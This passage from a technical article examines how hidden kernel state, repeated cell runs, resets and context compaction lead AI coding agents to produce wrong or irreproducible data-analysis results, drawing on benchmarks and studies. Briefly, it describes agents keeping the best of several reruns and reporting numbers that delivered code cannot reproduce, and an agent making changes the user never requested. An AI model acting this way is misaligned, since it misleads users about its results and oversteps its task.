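homes = homes[homes["price"] < 1_000_000]

# Cell 4
print(homes["price"].mean())
```

Suppose the data contains four home prices: 200,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 5,100,000. Cell 3 removes the most expensive home, and cell 4 prints the mean price, 300,000. The agent then decides to keep the expensive home, so it deletes cell 3 and reruns cell 4, which still prints 300,000. A clean run prints 1,500,000. The expensive home will also be missing from the training data of any model the agent trains in this session, although the notebook no longer contains any code that removes it.

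An edit can also leave old values behind, because it replaces the code without undoing what the code did. Suppose an agent corrects a wrong label with `train.loc[17, "label"] = 1`, then realises that it meant row 71. It changes the number and reruns the cell. Row 71 is now correct, but row 17 keeps the label from the first run. Both versions of the line are idempotent, so this problem can arise even in code that is safe to repeat. Freund and colleagues show the same effect with a three-row table. They fix it by assigning the whole column at once, so that each run replaces everything the previous run wrote.

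Renaming a function or variable leaves the old name defined in the session. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) describes a notebook whose developers renamed a function from `vsm_leaves_phi` to `vsm_phi` but missed some of the calls to it. Those calls kept working because the old function was still in memory. If the developers had then improved `vsm_phi`, the missed calls would have used the old version without warning.

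In a session that Macke and colleagues replayed, a user simulated a random process, stored the result as `w`, then renamed the variable to `W` and ran the simulation again. The plotting cell still used `w`, which held the first result. The user reran the cells about 20 times and got an identical plot every time before noticing the lower-case letter. This user expected the plot to change, but an old accuracy figure that reappears after a small code edit would attract much less suspicion.

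### One name for two things

A later cell can change what a name means in an earlier one. In this notebook, `mean` is first an average age and then an average accuracy:

```python
# Cell 3
mean = train["age"].mean()                        # 38.5

# Cell 4
test["age_filled"] = test["age"].fillna(mean)

# Cell 9
mean = cross_val_score(model, X, y).mean()        # 0.81
```

On its first run, cell 4 fills in missing ages with 38.5. If the agent later makes a small edit to cell 4 and reruns it, the cell reads a changed value and fills them in with 0.81, so the test table now contains people less than a year old. A clean run still gives 38.5. Writing the ages to a new column doesn't prevent this error, because it comes from the value the cell reads.

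If the cell that fills the missing ages came after cell 9 in the notebook, it would use 0.81 every time, and a clean run would not reveal the mistake.

Copied code can also use values left over from earlier code. One of Huang and colleagues' participants copied a block within a notebook and forgot to change a variable name, so the copy used the old variable's value. He noticed the mistake when he saw the plot, but later in the session he made it again without noticing.

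### Fitting a model again

Calling `fit` a second time does different things in different libraries. Most scikit-learn models start over unless the user asks them to continue. A Keras neural network continues from its current weights:

```python
# Cell 4
model = build_network()

# Cell 5
model.compile(optimizer=SGD(learning_rate=0.1), loss="mse")
model.fit(X, y, epochs=5)
```

If cell 5 trains a network for five passes through the data, running it twice trains the network for ten, although the code still specifies five. This is most misleading when the agent is comparing settings, because training with each new setting starts from the weights left by the previous run.

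The one-weight network from the crash example, with error (*w* − 3)², is enough to show this. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks the distance to the best value by a fifth. With a rate of 0.05, each step shrinks it by only a tenth. The weight starts at 0, and the agent takes five steps at 0.1, then changes the rate to 0.05 and reruns the training cell for five more:

| Learning rate | Error in the session | Error from a clean run |
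|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 3.14 |

The higher learning rate does better in a fair comparison, but the lower rate seems clearly better in the session because its run starts with a network that has already been trained for five steps. Creating the network in the same cell that trains it would prevent this, since each run would start with a new network.

### Random numbers that depend on earlier runs

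A random-number generator in Python follows a fixed sequence. The seed sets the starting point, and every draw moves the generator further along. Setting a seed at the top of a notebook makes a clean run repeatable, but rerunning a single cell draws the next numbers in the sequence instead of repeating the earlier ones.

```python
# Cell 1
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

# Cell 2
order = rng.permutation(1000)
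train_ids, test_ids = order[:800], order[800:]
```

Suppose cell 3 trains a model on the 800 training rows and cell 4 tests it on the other 200. The agent then reruns cell 2, perhaps after adding a line that prints the size of each part, and runs cell 4 again without retraining. The new split differs from the old one, and each new test row had an 80% chance of being in the old training set, so the model was trained on about 160 of the 200. If it is right on 70% of new rows and on all the rows it was trained on, its measured accuracy rises to 94%, while a clean run would still give 70%.

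Creating the generator inside cell 2 would give the same split on every run, as long as the number of rows stays the same. The repeated append changes the number of rows, so the same seed then produces a different split.

Random numbers that change between runs also give an agent extra chances to get a good score by luck. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* reports that picking the best result from different random seeds raised AUC by about 0.045, more than the 10% duplication did. An agent that reruns a training cell several times and keeps the best score does much the same thing, even if it never changes the seed.

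Setting a seed sometimes has no effect. Jiang and colleagues describe a bug in the fastai2 library, which created its own random number generator without using the user's seed, so results could differ even between two clean runs.

### Which mistakes agents are likely to make

None of these studies measured how often agents trigger each mechanism, so the following is inferred from how agents work. An agent often fixes a problem by sending a corrected block of code and running the whole block again. Rerunning the block can apply a change twice, continue training a model instead of starting over, or advance a random-number generator. These mistakes can happen even when cells run in order, and they are probably the main risk for agents.

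Stale values are also likely. An agent that changes a setting near the top of a long notebook has a good reason to skip the slow cells below it, and it may misjudge which of them depend on the setting. Values can go stale even in a harness that only adds new code to the end of the transcript, such as the one Mao and colleagues built, because the agent can redefine a function and forget to recompute the values that came from the old version.

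With that kind of harness, an agent can't delete a cell mid-session, but it can cause the same problem at the end by writing a tidy notebook or script that omits a step that changed the data. The delivered code would then produce a different number from the one reported, which came from the session.

Reused names cause trouble mainly when someone reruns earlier code after a name it uses has come to refer to something else. People often scroll up and rerun a cell. An agent would do the same when it finds a mistake in an early step and sends that step again.

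People are more likely than agents to run a cell by accident, because they can do it with one keystroke and without rereading the code, while an agent has to write out the code or specify the cell. Macke and colleagues found that users whose sessions had problems with stale values were more likely than others to run the next cell down. People also run into these problems while taking ordinary care. When Huang and colleagues asked their 20 participants to rerun their notebooks in order at the end of the session, two could not reproduce their earlier results.

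## Why do agents repeat code, and what happens when a session is reset?

Rerunning a whole block to correct one line can change the data, as the repeated logarithm did. But much of the code that agents repeat only adds running time, and some adds almost none.

Importing a library again is harmless, because Python keeps each module in memory after the first import and reuses it. But if the agent keeps its own functions in a file called `features.py`, edits the file and runs `import features` again, the kernel still uses the old functions. To use the new ones, the agent has to reload the module explicitly or restart the kernel.

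Reloading a large file or retraining a model from scratch usually wastes time because it gives the same result. Agents that search for a good machine-learning model often do this. One of them, AIDE, writes a complete program, scores it and then writes modified versions. In *stratum*, Phani, Strauss and Schelter (2026) found that half of the iterations in an AIDE run on a Kaggle competition changed 16% or fewer of the lines. Such agents mostly keep no variables between programs, so the unchanged lines run again each time.

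*Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes cases where separate attempts to improve the same program produced functionally identical code. A common benchmark limits each attempt to nine hours, so that is the most time one redundant attempt could waste.

### Two versions of one function

Repetition can change results when an agent writes a function a second time and the copies differ. Here an agent predicts who will repay a loan, and some applicants have left their income blank:

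```python
# Cell 2
def prepare(df):
    return df[["income"]].fillna(0)

# Cell 3
model = DecisionTreeClassifier(max_depth=3)
model.fit(prepare(train), train["repaid"])

# Cell 8
def prepare(df):
    return df[["income"]].fillna(40_000)

# Cell 9
predictions = model.predict(prepare(test))
```

Cell 3 trains the model with blank incomes set to 0. In cell 8 the agent needs to prepare the test table the same way, but it rewrites the function instead of calling the existing one, and the new version fills the blanks with a typical income of 40,000. Suppose people who leave their income blank rarely repay. The model has learned to predict default at an income of 0, but the test table lists those people's income as 40,000, so the model scores them as ordinary applicants.

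A clean run gives the same bad predictions. If the agent later reruns cell 3 to try a different `max_depth`, the result changes again, because `prepare` now refers to the version that ran last and the training table gets the 40,000 too. The agent may attribute the change in score to the new setting, and this time a clean run would not reproduce the new score.

### Why agents rewrite code they already have

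The closest measurements come from agents that repair and extend software projects, not from notebook sessions. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, studied 1,200 bug-fixing runs. They counted a script of at least five lines as a near-copy of an earlier one if at least 60% of the distinct lines across the two scripts appeared in both.

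Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote near-copies of earlier code in 21% of tasks, and these accounted for about 1% of the cost. Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness that works through shell commands, wrote them in 51% to 68% of tasks, depending on the model, and they accounted for 8% to 10% of its cost. The agents also reran tests without changing the code. In one run, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and got the same module error each time.

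Between 40% and 49% of the near-copies immediately followed the script they resembled, and were typically small revisions that the agent sent as a whole new script. Others came six or more steps later. Hu and colleagues explain that a throwaway script leaves nothing to reuse. A script saved in a file, they add, becomes less prominent to the agent as the run gets longer, and writing it again can be easier than finding and editing it. When they added seven general instructions, including one to save and revise scripts, near-copies fell by 66% in one configuration and by less than 1% in another.

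A persistent runtime such as the one Mao and colleagues built keeps functions from throwaway scripts available, but the agent may not reuse them. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 chains of five programming tasks, in which later tasks could build on functions the agent had written earlier. The agents opened nearly all of those functions, but the share they called fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth. By then, 50.8% of the chains contained a rewritten version of existing code. The share of tests passed barely changed, so the copies did little visible harm over five tasks, but anyone fixing a bug later would have to fix it in every copy.

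In one configuration, Ma and colleagues varied the information the agent received about its earlier work. When the prompt listed the existing functions and encouraged reuse, the agent called 67.8% of the functions it needed. When the prompt contained their full source code, the agent called only 29.2%, about the same as with no information. That prompt did not encourage reuse, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a notebook agent's transcript is closer to the full source code than to a short list, so having the old function in the transcript may do little to stop the agent from writing a duplicate.

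Notebooks written by people also tend to contain copied code. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) attributes this to Jupyter's limited support for turning code into reusable parts.

### When the variables disappear

A reset deletes the kernel's variables but not the agent's transcript. The transcript still contains the line that trained `model`, and perhaps the resulting accuracy, so an agent that relies on it will expect `model` to exist. The next cell that uses `model` stops with an undefined-name error.

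How easily a session loses its state depends on where the code runs. In OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a hosted sandbox for Python, the container (the isolated machine that runs the code) expires after 20 minutes without use. It can't be reactivated, and the Python objects in its memory are lost. A user who takes a lunch break halfway through an analysis may return to find that the agent still has the full transcript, but the kernel no longer holds any of the variables the earlier code created.

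Anthropic's *Code execution tool* saves the container after about five minutes of inactivity, and a request with the container's ID can restore it for up to 30 days after its creation. Python variables survive between requests only in newer versions of the tool, and only when the model can call other tools from inside its code. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts those versions, but its variables don't persist. Anthropic warns that when an application offers a second place to run code, Claude sometimes assumes that the two share variables. That could cause an undefined-name error even without a reset.

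A timeout can also erase the agent's variables from the kernel. In *SpatialClaw* (2026), a system for spatial reasoning about images, the harness clears them when a cell runs too long, then restores the input images and tools and notifies the agent.

An incomplete reset is worse because it may not cause an error. Some harnesses undo an agent's mistakes by using Git to restore the project's files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that this doesn't change the running process. If an agent damages `train.csv`, loads it and then restores the file, the kernel still has the damaged table in memory, and the next model trains on it.

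### Rebuilding the work

After a complete reset, the agent has to load the data, prepare it and train the model again. This can help, because rerunning the final code in order is nearly a clean run and may reveal hidden state in the old session.

But the agent may write a shorter version of the earlier steps and leave one out. Suppose the old session removed 300 duplicate rows in a separate cell, and the new code goes straight from loading the data to training. The code runs without an error, and the agent then compares the score of a model trained on 10,300 rows with earlier scores from models trained on 10,000.

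Recovering even one value can take many steps, because it depends on other values that are also missing. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measured this with artificial tasks made of linked calculations. Reconstructing one missing result took an average of 13 to 45 calculations, depending on how the steps were linked, if no value was calculated more than once. In 88 other trials, a model chose which earlier values to look up and software did the arithmetic. The model succeeded in 69 trials, always with the minimum number of lookups, and stopped too soon in the other 19.

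Missing values can also cause errors that spread to later steps. In one 64-step run with limited memory, 19 steps went wrong because an input was missing, and 26 more went wrong because the agent calculated correctly from answers that were already wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues removed results from the text the model could read, not from a kernel. A missing kernel variable would normally raise an error, so errors are more likely to spread this way when the agent fills the gap with a guess.

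### Agents trained for one runtime and run in another

An agent can avoid losing work in a reset by printing or saving whatever it will need later. Whether it does so depends partly on its training. Developers often train agents on transcripts of successful runs, and *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) observes that these transcripts contain the agent's actions but don't explicitly state the rules of the runtime.

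May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, tested what happens when the rule on whether variables survive from one step to the next changes after training. They call this rule a "runtime contract". Their main task is a puzzle with 40 to 65 items, each with a hidden weight, value and class. The agent writes Python that calls tools to list, inspect and take items, and it must collect as much value as it can within a weight limit. Only four of the 26 possible classes are allowed, and the agent finds out which ones by trying to take items. It can't put back an item it has taken.

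Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved each puzzle twice, once in a persistent runtime and once in a stateless one. The researchers kept a puzzle only if both solutions passed their quality checks, and used 1,000 pairs of solutions. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the persistent solutions and another on the stateless ones. The persistent solutions store the item records in a variable and use it later, whereas the stateless ones print the records and rebuild them from the transcript.

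Both agents attempted the same 25 new puzzles in both runtimes, with up to 40 steps per puzzle. The researchers also limited how many tool calls the code in one step could make. A limit of 80 rarely interfered, while a limit of 25 often cut the code short. Quality is the value of the items the agent took, divided by the best possible value:

| Training | Runtime in the test | Quality, limit 80 | Tokens per puzzle, limit 80 | Quality, limit 25 | Tokens per puzzle, limit 25 |
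|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 37,000 | 0.66 | 113,000 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 162,000 | 0.07 | 498,000 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 128,000 | 0.12 | 288,000 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 146,000 | 0.26 | 172,000 |

With the loose limit, the agent trained with persistence scored 0.77 for quality when it had persistence and 0.61 when it didn't. Without persistence, it also used 4.4 times as many tokens, and an average of 3.8 steps per puzzle failed because a variable no longer existed. The drop in quality is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.32), so the main problem here was the repeated work. With the tight limit, quality was 0.66 with persistence and 0.07 without it.

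The agent trained without persistence did worse in the persistent runtime at both limits. Agents seem to need practice with variables that persist before they benefit from them.

The researchers fine-tuned small models on artificial puzzles, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about today's leading agents or about data analysis. They also changed the instructions along with the runtime. For the stateless runtime, they told the agent in the prompt that variables would reset and included examples of printing and rebuilding them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing variables from the effect of the new instructions. The agent kept relying on its variables despite those instructions, though a larger model might follow them better.

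The effect of the tight limit is easier to isolate because the researchers changed the limit while keeping the agent and the runtime the same. Tightening it widened the gap between the two runtimes by 0.44. The gap widened by 0.40 to 0.55 when May and colleagues repeated the test with the same agents and then with retrained versions of two other small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### How a tight limit turned waste into failure

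The agent did not run out of tool calls overall. Forty steps of 25 calls make 1,000, and the puzzle needs roughly 50 observations. The problem was that the limit interrupted a job the agent had planned to finish in one step. For a puzzle with 60 items, it works like this:

1. The agent writes a loop that lists the items and inspects every one, storing the records in a variable. This takes 61 calls.
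2. With a limit of 80, the loop finishes and leaves 19 calls for taking items in the same step. If the agent needs the records again later, it has to repeat the loop, which is wasteful but works.
3. With a limit of 25, the runtime stops the code after the listing and 24 inspections.
4. The stateless runtime then deletes the 24 records.
5. In the next step, the agent starts the loop from the beginning, inspects the same 24 items and hits the limit in the same place.

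In a persistent runtime the 24 records survive, so the agent can carry on from item 25 and finish inspecting in the third step.

The recorded runs match this closely. With the tight limit and no persistence, the agent made an average of 681 inspections per puzzle but saw only 25.7 different items, so 96% of its inspections were repeats. It had seen 23.6 items after the first step. It ran out of steps in 23 of the 25 puzzles, and allowing four times as many steps and somewhat more time did not help.

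Seeing too few items only partly explains the agent's low score. The best selection from the items it had seen would have scored 0.71 on average. The agent scored about a tenth of that because it used up calls on repeated inspections that it needed to work out the allowed classes and take items.

### Why restoring the variables was not enough

May and colleagues then changed the stateless runtime to keep variables for the next step whenever the limit cut the code short. This eliminated the missing-variable errors after those interruptions but recovered only 17% of the lost quality, and the agent started over as often as before. When the researchers also told the agent which variables had been kept, it started over after 31% of interruptions instead of 86%, but its score did not improve. The rest of the prompt still described a runtime that resets, so the agent had conflicting instructions.

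Two other tasks show that the limit matters only when it interrupts the agent's work. In one, the agent had to work out a hidden mathematical rule by testing inputs. It tested a few at a time and never reached the limit. The agent trained with persistence still scored lower without it, at 0.41 instead of 0.69 under the loose limit and 0.33 instead of 0.70 under the tight one. With only 16 puzzles, the difference between the two limits could be chance.

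In the other, the agent had to navigate a network of locks and traps. When the researchers restricted its map tool so that mapping took many more calls, the tight limit interrupted the agent constantly, and scores fell in both runtimes. Even when the runtime kept its old variables, the agent nearly always started its map over after an interruption.

A time limit could cause the same problem in a notebook session. Anthropic's tool, for example, allows 90 seconds per Python cell when the model calls other tools from its code, and the newest version states the limit in the tool's description so that Claude can plan around it. Suppose a harness has a 90-second limit and clears all variables after a timeout, as *SpatialClaw* does. An agent that puts 50 seconds of data preparation and 60 seconds of training into one cell will lose the prepared data along with the unfinished model, and the cell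 will time out again every time the agent reruns it. If the agent splits the work into two cells, both will finish.

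## Does an agent's record of its own steps protect it from hidden state?

An agent has a written record of every step it has taken, which a person working in a notebook usually lacks. A saved notebook keeps only the latest version of each cell. Mao and colleagues argue that hidden state is less of a problem for agents than for people, because an agent can read the full history before deciding what to do next.

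An equation from Ran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CaveAgent*, helps to explain why this could work. They describe a persistent runtime as

*S*ₜ = Exec(*c*ₜ, *S*ₜ₋₁)

where *S*ₜ is everything in the kernel's memory after step *t*, and *c*ₜ is the code that the agent runs in that step. If the agent knows the starting state *S*₀ and has every piece of code since then, it can in principle work out what the kernel contains, provided that the data files haven't changed and the code draws no unpredictable random numbers. Take the table to which an agent appended the same 200 rows three times. The saved notebook contains that cell once, but the transcript contains all three runs, so the agent can work out that the table has 1,600 rows.

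An agent's transcript of its own steps protects it from hidden state only if the transcript is complete, and the agent knows how the session began and reasons correctly from the transcript. Anyone who later relies on the notebook needs the transcript too.

### How well agents work with persistent variables

Mao and colleagues compared their persistent harness, I-PTC, with a stateless runtime. I-PTC also let the agent look up tool descriptions when needed and carried notes about past tool errors over to later tasks.

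The 240 tasks used simulated services such as calendars, restaurant search, grocery delivery and payments. In one task, the agent finds times when four people can meet, then learns that one of them can't come and has to list the extra times that now work. None of the tasks involved training a model.

| Model | Tasks passed, stateless | Tasks passed, I-PTC | Tokens per task, stateless | Tokens per task, I-PTC |
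|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 80.0% | 60,000 | 48,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8% | 82.9% | 95,000 | 65,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.2% | 82.9% | 184,000 | 85,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.9% | 80.6% | 218,000 | 112,000 |

Seven of the ten models in the full comparison passed more tasks with I-PTC, and all ten used fewer tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 passed slightly fewer tasks, but the difference is within the variation between runs. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeds that variation.

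Persistence explains only part of these differences. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, keeping the variables raised the pass rate by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points with everything else unchanged, and several of the gains could be chance. Persistence alone did not save tokens. GPT-5.4 mini used 129,000 tokens per task with persistence alone and 72,000 without it. Most of the token saving came from looking up tool descriptions on demand.

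The agents did use old variables. When Mao and colleagues reran each of GPT-5.4's cells in an empty kernel, 61% failed because something from an earlier cell was missing. But the researchers did not count how often an agent used a stale value, so the experiment doesn't directly test their claim about hidden state. They acknowledge that stale variables could cause errors and that longer sessions might make this worse. None of their tasks had more than two rounds of instructions, and in the runs where they measured memory, the variables never took up more than 0.44 megabytes, far less than a typical training table.

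### Large objects that the agent never reads

For machine learning, the best reason to keep variables in memory is that some objects are too large to pass through text. An agent can't copy a million-row table or a trained network into its transcript, but it can refer to either by name. The agent could save some objects to files instead, but Ran and colleagues point out that it would have to write extra code to save and reload them, and that other objects, such as an open database connection, can't be saved to a file.

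*CaveAgent* compares its agent with a version that also had a persistent kernel but could not receive or hand over Python objects directly. The test used 30 tasks with Apple and Google share prices. The agent succeeded on all the data queries, against 80% for the other version, and used about half as many tokens. It succeeded on 90% of the chart tasks, against 40%, and both versions completed all the analysis tasks. The results support passing objects by name, but they don't compare a persistent kernel with a stateless one, because both versions kept their variables.

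This design also deliberately leaves gaps in the transcript. If an agent in *CaveAgent* prints too much of an object, the harness returns an error message that suggests printing a summary instead. The equation still holds, but the agent can't work out the result of a calculation on data it has never seen.

Wang and colleagues' crash-prediction experiment gives some idea of how much this matters, although it used notebooks written by people. GPT-5 correctly predicted and explained 56.8% of the crashes from the ordered code alone and 71.2% when it also had the kernel summaries. Unlike a working agent, it did not see the cells' printed outputs, which might have supplied some of the missing facts. The summaries helped least with crashes caused by skipped cells, which fits Mao and colleagues' argument that a list of what ran is good evidence about order but poor evidence about data.

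### Sessions that someone else started

Users often ask an agent to continue a notebook they have already worked on. The agent then has no transcript of the earlier work, only the saved file and perhaps a live kernel. A post on the personal blog tianpan.co describes an agent that edits cell 12 without knowing that the user reran cell 3 an hour earlier with different data.

The post also warns, without giving measurements, that agents treat saved outputs as current evidence. Suppose a user trains a model to predict loan defaults and gets an accuracy of 0.91. The user then notices that one column, the number of collection letters sent, reveals which borrowers defaulted. They edit the data-preparation cell to remove that column, save the notebook without rerunning it and ask an agent to improve the model.

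The agent reads the code, which no longer uses the column, and the output, which still shows 0.91. It tries a better model, gets 0.84, and discards the model because the score looks like a step backwards. If it had rerun the original model on the corrected data, it would have got 0.79 and seen that the new model was an improvement. The execution counts don't show that the output is out of date, because editing a cell doesn't change its count.

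A clean run before the agent starts would replace the old outputs and give the agent a known starting state. Hidden state can return if someone else later uses the same kernel. Ran and colleagues deliberately let several agents share a kernel. In their demonstration, a simulated town, one agent changes a weather object and the others can read the new value without receiving a message. That is convenient for a simulation, but an agent's own transcript no longer accounts for everything in memory. If the shared object were a training table, one agent could filter it while another was comparing models on it.

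### When the harness shortens the history

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many harnesses replace older parts of a long transcript with a summary. Developers call this compaction. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI compacts the history when it passes 50% of the model's limit, keeping the most recent 30% word for word and summarising the rest.

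A summary can be accurate and still leave out what the agent needs to work out the kernel's contents. A summary of the repeated append might record that the agent added the rows from `extra.csv` to the training table, but not how many times the cell ran. An agent relying on it would expect 1,200 rows when the table has 1,600. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) makes the general point that the harness has to write the summary before it is clear what the agent will need later. Each new summary also builds on the last one, so repeated compaction can only lose more information.

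Summaries can also add mistakes. *Slipstream* (2026) gives examples from real coding and web-browsing agents. In one, the agent had narrowed its search to three candidates, and the summary dropped the correct one. In another, the summary turned a small fix into an instruction to remove every call to a function, and the agent made changes that the user hadn't asked for. Neither mistake caused an immediate error.

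After compaction, the agent may not be able to tell which statements in its summary came from real output and which the summariser inferred. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. This count shows how much agents depend on their summaries, but it alone doesn't prove that the summaries caused the failures, since agents presumably follow them in successful runs too.

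Some harnesses keep the full history in a separate store that the agent can search. However, *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) explains that an agent has little reason to look for what the harness removed if it doesn't know what that was. For example, an agent that believes its table has 1,200 rows won't search for evidence of extra appends. A harness could help by listing what it removed and by labelling the statements in the summary as earlier claims that the agent hasn't checked.

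Compression may cause problems beyond the loss of facts. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that it also weakens an agent's grasp of what it has finished and what remains to be done. In a notebook, an agent that wrongly thinks a step is unfinished may apply it again. The experiments couldn't fully separate the effects of missing information from those of poor use of the information that remained. None of these studies of compaction measured errors in a notebook's kernel.

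An agent can fail to use information that is in its transcript, and keeping the whole history in view is not always better. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the full history with a short index of earlier findings that the agent could open when needed. Average success on shopping, travel and formal reasoning tasks rose by 4.55 percentage points, and the agent used 43.2% fewer tokens.

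### Accuracy over a long session

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on long data-analysis sessions by agents. The researchers turned Kaggle notebooks into 68 tasks with 2,225 requests in total, or about 33 per task. The agent works in one Jupyter kernel throughout, receives the session history with each request and can take up to 40 steps to answer it. The researchers wrote or checked reference code for every request. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human reviewers' grades 93% of the time in a sample of 450.

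Later requests depend on earlier ones, and the farthest link goes back 11.3 requests on average. In a 36-request task about Netflix, the agent builds scores for different markets. Request 18 is a what-if that changes the film-length cutoff for that answer only. Request 24 requires the current top markets' scores as they stood at request 12, before a later penalty changed them.

Five models attempted the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 48.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 43.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 41.6%, Kimi K2.6 with 39.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 32.0%. Newer models would probably score higher, so the way accuracy changes within a session is more informative than the averages. It fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a session and the last. It also depended on what the user asked the agent to do with its earlier work:

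| Type of request | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New definition | Call users with at least 10 sessions "high-activity" | 44.4% |
| Lasting change | Use 20 sessions as the cutoff from now on | 32.2% |
| Temporary change | Try a cutoff of 5 for this answer only | 28.5% |
| Return to an earlier version | Go back to the first definition | 22.2% |

Mistakes that carry forward explain some of the decline. If an agent calculates a score incorrectly in request 4, its answers to requests 10 and 20 may be wrong even if its later code is correct. Xu and colleagues call this a cascade error. They used a coding agent to classify 3,207 wrong answers, and cascade errors were the most common of the three types they linked to long sessions. The others were using the wrong version of the analysis and, less often, failing to recall earlier information. Together, the three types made up 52% of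 GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. These shares are approximate, because human reviewers who labelled 200 cases without seeing the original labels chose the same label in 81.5% of cases.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the analysis in a correct state, and that allowing more steps would not solve it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 170 steps per task and GPT-5.4 averaged 69, yet GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate. The agents also took fewer steps per request as a session went on, with an average drop of about 4.3. Some of this drop was efficient because the agents could reuse earlier work, but it also gave them fewer chances to find mistakes in that work.

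The agents' accuracy fell steeply even though they had started the sessions themselves and had the history of their own steps. This is a serious problem for the ordered-history argument.

Agents do much better when the task is simpler. Ran and colleagues tested four models on smart-home and bank-account scenarios of 40 turns each and checked the variables in the kernel directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 got everything right, and the weakest model, Qwen3 Coder, averaged 81%. The agents in those tests mostly had to update variables as instructed, while in LongDS they also had to work out which of several earlier versions the user meant.

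### Forgetting the plan or misjudging the kernel

The "state" in LongDS includes definitions and assumptions that the user and agent have agreed on, as well as values in the kernel. These can go wrong separately. Consider the high-activity users from the table:

```python
# Request 1
active = users[users["sessions"] >= 10]

# Request 5: a lasting change
active = users[users["sessions"] >= 20]

# Request 9: a cutoff of 5, for this answer only
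active = users[users["sessions"] >= 5]
print(active["retained"].mean())

# Request 10: retention by region
print(active.groupby("region")["retained"].mean())
```

Request 10 should use the cutoff of 20, but `active` still contains everyone with at least 5 sessions. The agent may have forgotten that the cutoff of 5 was temporary. Or it may remember this but wrongly believe that `active` still contains the group from request 5, which leads to the same wrong answer.

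If the agent is wrong about what the kernel holds, printing the lowest number of sessions in `active` would reveal the mistake, because it expects at least 20. If it has forgotten the agreement, the result of that check would seem correct, and the agent would need to reread the user's requests to find the mistake. *Harness Engineering* reports that Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, keeps the user's earlier messages alongside its summaries, which would preserve the agreement about the cutoff but not the fact that request 9 overwrote `active`.

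LongDS does not report the two separately. Its category for using the wrong version of the analysis could include both, and a wrong value left in `active` could also cause cascade errors. Its results therefore don't measure how often hidden state occurs.

One of its experiments comes closer to separating them. Xu and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on most of the tasks, clearing the kernel once partway through but keeping the history, and compared its accuracy on the remaining requests with the original run. Clearing the kernel raised accuracy slightly in tasks where the original accuracy on those requests was below 70%, but lowered it substantially in tasks where the original accuracy was above 70%. They suggest that a reset removes bad values from sessions that have gone wrong and useful ones from sessions that have gone well.

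That explanation is plausible, but chance could produce a similar pattern. Even without a reset, a task that scored 20% partly through bad luck would probably score higher on a second attempt, and one that scored 90% partly through good luck would probably score lower. Rerunning the tasks without clearing the kernel would show how much of the difference comes from the reset.

### A notebook without its failed attempts

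The person who receives the notebook may not have a complete transcript, even if the agent does. Agents often tidy up their work, and some harnesses do this automatically. *DatawiseAgent* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-science agent that works in notebook cells. When a cell fails, the agent first tries to repair it. In a second stage, called post-filtering, it reviews the attempts and replaces them with clean code.

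They have good reason to remove failed attempts from the history, because these take up space and, they argue, can lead the model into new mistakes. When they removed both the repair and clean-up stages, GPT-4o mini completed 87.8% of modelling tasks, down from 98.6%. This supports using the two stages together but doesn't show how much the clean-up contributed.

Removing a failed attempt from the record does not undo its effect on the kernel. If the harness replaced both runs of the income cell with one correct cell but left the variables alone, the notebook would show a single log transform even though the income values in the training table had been transformed twice. The agent also works from the cleaned history, so neither it nor the reader would see evidence of the extra transform.

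Backtracking carries the same risk. *DatawiseAgent* can abandon an approach and return to an earlier point in its plan to try another. If the abandoned approach dropped rows from a table, returning to that point does not restore them.

A developer could give the model the cleaned history and keep the original for the user to inspect. That would preserve the benefit of a shorter history, but the user would have to read a long log to find one repeated cell.

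### Which mistakes a complete transcript can reveal

How useful a complete transcript is depends on the kind of mistake:

| Mistake | What the agent could find in its transcript |
|---|---|
| It appended the same rows three times | Three runs of the same cell |
| It fixed a function but kept results from the old version | The results come before the fix |
| It scored an old model because training had failed | The training error comes before the score |
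| A user changed a table in the same kernel | Nothing, unless the harness also records the user's code |
| The training and test tables have different columns | The difference, if it printed the column names of both |
| It created artificial rows before splitting the data | Both steps, but no sign that their order is wrong |

The record helps most with the mistakes in the first three rows, which are also among the hardest for a reader to find in a saved notebook. But the agent still has to look for the problem and reason correctly about what it finds, and the LongDS results suggest that it often won't in a long session. Checking the kernel can be easier. For the repeated append, `len(train)` would return 1,600, so the agent wouldn't need to count past runs, but it would still have to know that the correct number was 1,200.

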